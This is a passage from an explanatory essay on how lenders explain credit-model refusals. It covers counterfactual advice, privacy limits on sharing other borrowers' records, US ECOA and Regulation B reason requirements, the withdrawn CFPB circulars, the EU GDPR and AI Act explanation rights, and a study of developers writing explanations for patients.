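Her prospects are better under a repaired model. Suppose it ignores the code and computes g = −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, again predicting default above 0. These weights are stipulated too, but the model gets 4 of the 6 training loans right, the best possible score without the code. The applicant scores 0.5, so the lender refuses her. Each of these changes would bring her score down to 0 and get her approved:

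| Change | New debt | New missed payments | Distance | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | Only the debt part |
| Lower missed payments | 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | No, they have already happened |
| Lower debt | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | Yes, if she can afford to repay it |

A search for the smallest change would return the first row, but that is useless as advice because she can't undo a missed payment. Software that advises customers therefore needs information on which features a person can change, in which direction and over what time. Age, for example, can only increase. The software also has to favour real changes over false statements, since an applicant can lower the debt on her form without repaying anything.

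Advice that is feasible today may not hold next year, because the threshold may move if the lender retrains the model while the customer is paying off her debt. The lender should say how long it will honour the advice, or make clear that the advice is not a promise.

Feasibility matters less when the customer wants to challenge the decision. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex would turn a refusal into an approval, she can't act on that, but it is strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. An engineer should run that test on many applications during the audit, before any customer has reason to ask for it.

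### Why the lender can't show her T3

An engineer can compare loan A with T3, its nearest repaid loan, in every detail. Showing the applicant the same comparison would reveal another borrower's debt, payment history and loan outcome. Even without a name, she might recognise the borrower from these details in a small town, or if the comparison included more than three features.

The insurer that hoped to tell customers how it had priced similar drivers would have run into the same problem. Editing the neighbour doesn't always solve it either. NICE copies values from a real neighbour until the prediction flips, so a lender using it might tell an applicant that she needed capital gains of exactly $5,178, a figure from a real person's record. For a letter, the lender could round the number, or generate a counterfactual by searching for the smallest feasible change to the applicant's own record.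 A counterfactual based on her own record also answers her question more directly than somebody else's loan does.

Lenders have their own reasons to disclose less. With enough detailed explanations, a competitor could work out much of the model, and applicants could learn which answers get a loan approved. An engineer auditing the model wants to find features that applicants could exploit, but the bank does not want applicants to find them first.

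### What a US lender has to tell her

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant who is refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. The same applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can give the reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to get them.

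The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, sets out the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit, as with the Bureau's example, "age of automobile". There is no fixed number of reasons, but the Bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

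However, the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A US applicant can therefore receive a letter that follows the rules and still not know how much a factor counted, or what value would have been enough.

The lender in the example would have to name the collections code, because the code was the principal reason. It could not substitute "debt", even though that sounds more sensible. It also could not just write that she had failed to reach the required score, which Regulation B expressly treats as insufficient. The separate list of factors that hurt her credit score, which another law requires, would not be enough either.

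The reasons given to a customer must also explain the decision, which is not always the same as explaining the model. If an application passes the scoring model but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Even an accurate attribution for the model's output would not explain the refusal.

### How a lender can choose the principal reasons

The CFPB commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons for a decision made with a scoring system. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. The commentary also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results.

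The two methods can give different letters. In this table, the six training loans stand in for all applicants, and T3, at −0.5, is the only one that passes narrowly. A positive number means that the factor counted against the applicant:

| Factor | Compared with all six loans | Compared with T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Collections code | 2.0 | 3.0 |

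The first column matches loan A's SHAP values, which also compare the loan with the average. The second column uses a different baseline and leaves the code as the only reason, since the applicant has the same debt as T3 and fewer missed payments. She wants to know what separates her from people who just got a loan, and the second comparison comes closer to showing that. An engineer looking for anything unusual in the model may prefer the first.

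In a more complicated model, a factor has no fixed number of points, so the lender has to pick an attribution method. The choice between conditional and interventional values has legal consequences. Conditional values can help an engineer find proxies, but they may give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the lender gave that feature as a reason in a letter, it would be citing a factor it never scored, which the commentary rules out.

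According to the law firm Hudson Cook, CFPB examiners reported that some car-loan companies had not checked whether their processes for selecting the reasons they give customers produced accurate results. The examiners also saw a risk that some of the many input variables in these companies' models were proxies for characteristics that ECOA forbids lenders to use, which is the kind of problem an audit looks for.

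### What happened to the CFPB's circulars?

The Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in Circular 2022-03, CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. In an endnote, the Bureau added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. A lender would therefore need the engineer's checks on an attribution method before using it to give customers reasons.

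The Bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), along with CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), which dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for refusals. The National Consumer Law Center, an American non-profit, counts 67 withdrawn documents in NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its conclusion that the Bureau did not question the content of any of them goes a little too far, because the Bureau complained that many of its guidance documents went beyond the law and criticised one about bank fees in particular. But the Bureau made no specific objection to either circular on refusals. Its main reasons for the withdrawal were that it now wants to issue guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back enforcement.

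Lenders still had a legal duty to give reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which both remain in force. According to CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, a circular is a statement of policy and imposes no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. The Bureau did amend Regulation B in 2026, but the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists changes only to the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Applicants may still have less protection in practice if the Bureau brings fewer cases, although state authorities and other federal agencies can also enforce consumer finance law.

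It is unclear whether the Bureau has replaced the withdrawn 2022 circular. In July 2026, the head of a risk-management company wrote in a mortgage trade magazine that the Bureau had issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May (Liput, 2026, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*). The circular described there makes the same points as the 2022 one, and its number differs by one digit, so the simplest explanation is a mix-up between the two.

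The Bureau's own site has no confirmation of the report. The circular wasn't among the latest entries on CFPB's *Recent updates* in early December 2026, but that page mostly lists press releases and reports. The compliance-software company Ncontracts also reports that the Bureau removed thousands of pages from its site starting in May 2026, which makes a missing page weaker evidence. The Bureau published its earlier circulars in the Federal Register, so a lender should check there before citing a new one. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a law firm's list last updated on 2 April 2026, lists both earlier circulars as withdrawn. Until an official text of the new circular appears, it is safer to treat Circular 2022-03 as withdrawn and not replaced.

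### What the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2025

European customers can ask for a fuller explanation than Regulation B requires. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

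A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked the company behind the assessment how it had used her data. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

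The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, so a counterfactual explanation may satisfy the GDPR. The lender could tell the applicant with the collections code that it would have approved her without the code. The Court did not say that the change has to be one she can make. The right exists so that people can check and contest a decision, and to do that she needs to know about the code even though she can't remove it.

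The company also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court decided that a company can't refuse on that ground alone. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies to protected data about other people, so a lender that believes it can only explain a refusal by using T3's record would have to give that record to the authority or court, not to the applicant.

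This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A loan officer's involvement may mean that the right doesn't apply, but not always. In an earlier case, decided in December 2023 and concerning the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### When does Article 86 of the AI Act apply?

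Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if a decision isn't fully automated. It covers a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Annex III's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated refusal.

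The date when the right begins is less clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the original text gave Article 86 no separate date. A 2026 amendment then moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and did not mention Article 86.

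That wording can be read in two ways. Taken literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. If Article 6 does not apply until December 2027, a lender can argue that its model is not yet a high-risk system, so Article 86 does not cover it.

The second reading seems stronger, because Article 86 can't be applied without a classification. It also fits the Act's exemption for high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, which ends if their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed to move that cut-off along with the postponed duties. Articles 111 and 113 contain the exemption and the dates, so their adopted wording is the place to look for a firm answer. A European lender gains little by waiting, since the GDPR already requires it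 to explain fully automated refusals.

### What happens when developers write for customers?

These laws leave it to the lender to turn a model's output into something a customer can use, and the task often falls to a developer. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers do this by studying 194 students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. Most had some professional or research experience, 63% of them as data scientists.

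The students received a neural network that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the system in general, for instance in a handbook for nurses, and a single result, for instance in a handout for the patient. The task took about eight hours. Beforehand, they attended lectures and a lab session that mostly covered technical methods such as LIME.

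In the first experiment, 124 students also received a policy on explanations. Some got a single sentence and others a detailed list of requirements, and the stated purpose varied too. Neither difference had much effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave 70 students the detailed policy and graded them on following it. They complied with more of the requirements, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand.

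The researchers judged that people without expertise in machine learning probably could not understand 88% of the solutions. Almost all of the explanations of single results (98%) marked parts of the eye photograph, and nearly half did not describe what the marked areas meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Of the explanations for patients, 22% used medical terms that a patient was unlikely to know, and only four passed a test for the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, which the detailed policy required.

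Only a few of the students' handouts explained what the result meant for the patient or what she should do next, which would have mattered most to her. One of the better ones named the disease, described it as serious and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. Even the good handouts contained more than the clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted would have wanted. Those clinicians preferred to omit the marked-up image.

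The 88% figure is based on the researchers' own judgment. They did not test the explanations on nurses or patients, and they acknowledge that their background may have made them stricter than ordinary readers. The students also had no doctor to consult, whereas a company's developers might. But the reading-level results don't depend on anyone's opinion, and many students admitted they found it hard to write plainly. One argued that engineers should be "working on actual systems" instead of writing documentation.

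The students were explaining a decision to a patient, but their habits would have served them well in an audit. An engineer wants to see the marked pixels, the error rates for each group and the confusion matrix, a table of which classes the model mixes up. She knows what they mean and what to test next.

### Should one explanation serve both?

The best argument for giving engineers and customers the same explanation is honesty. If a lender writes a separate explanation for customers, it can drift towards whatever sounds reasonable. For example, a credit officer who finds "collections code" embarrassing may be tempted to write "debt" instead. If customers see the same list of factors as the engineers, they may also spot a defect that the engineers missed.

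Having to explain decisions can also improve the model. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB quoted courts as saying that lenders who know they must give reasons will be discouraged from discriminating. It added that applicants who learn the reasons can correct mistakes in their data. Separate systems for explaining and auditing also cost more. The credit-risk firm in Bhatt and colleagues' study used the same Shapley values for its analysts' review before launch and for customer support staff afterwards.

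Conversely, the qualities that make an explanation good for an audit often make it bad for a customer. The engineer needs T3's record, which the applicant shouldn't see. The engineer also needs infeasible changes, which the applicant can't use, and every odd detail, which she would get lost in. Shortening the explanation to suit her would do just as much harm to the audit. A list of four reasons could leave out a fifth-ranked feature that turns out to be a leak, and a method that offers only feasible changes would never try deleting the code.

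The audit itself may also suffer when an engineer knows that customers will read her tool's output, because she has one more reason to prefer presentable explanations, even if they hide a defect.

It makes sense, then, to base both explanations on the same evidence but write them separately. The lender can use one validated record of which factors the model used for each decision, so that the letter can't name a factor the model ignored. The engineer gets the full record and the training data. Someone who knows what applicants ask should write the letter, check that any advice is feasible, and test it on people who have never seen the model. Nahar and colleagues report that end users generally don't want technical detail and would rather know that a model was involved, what data it used and whether an outside party has audited it.
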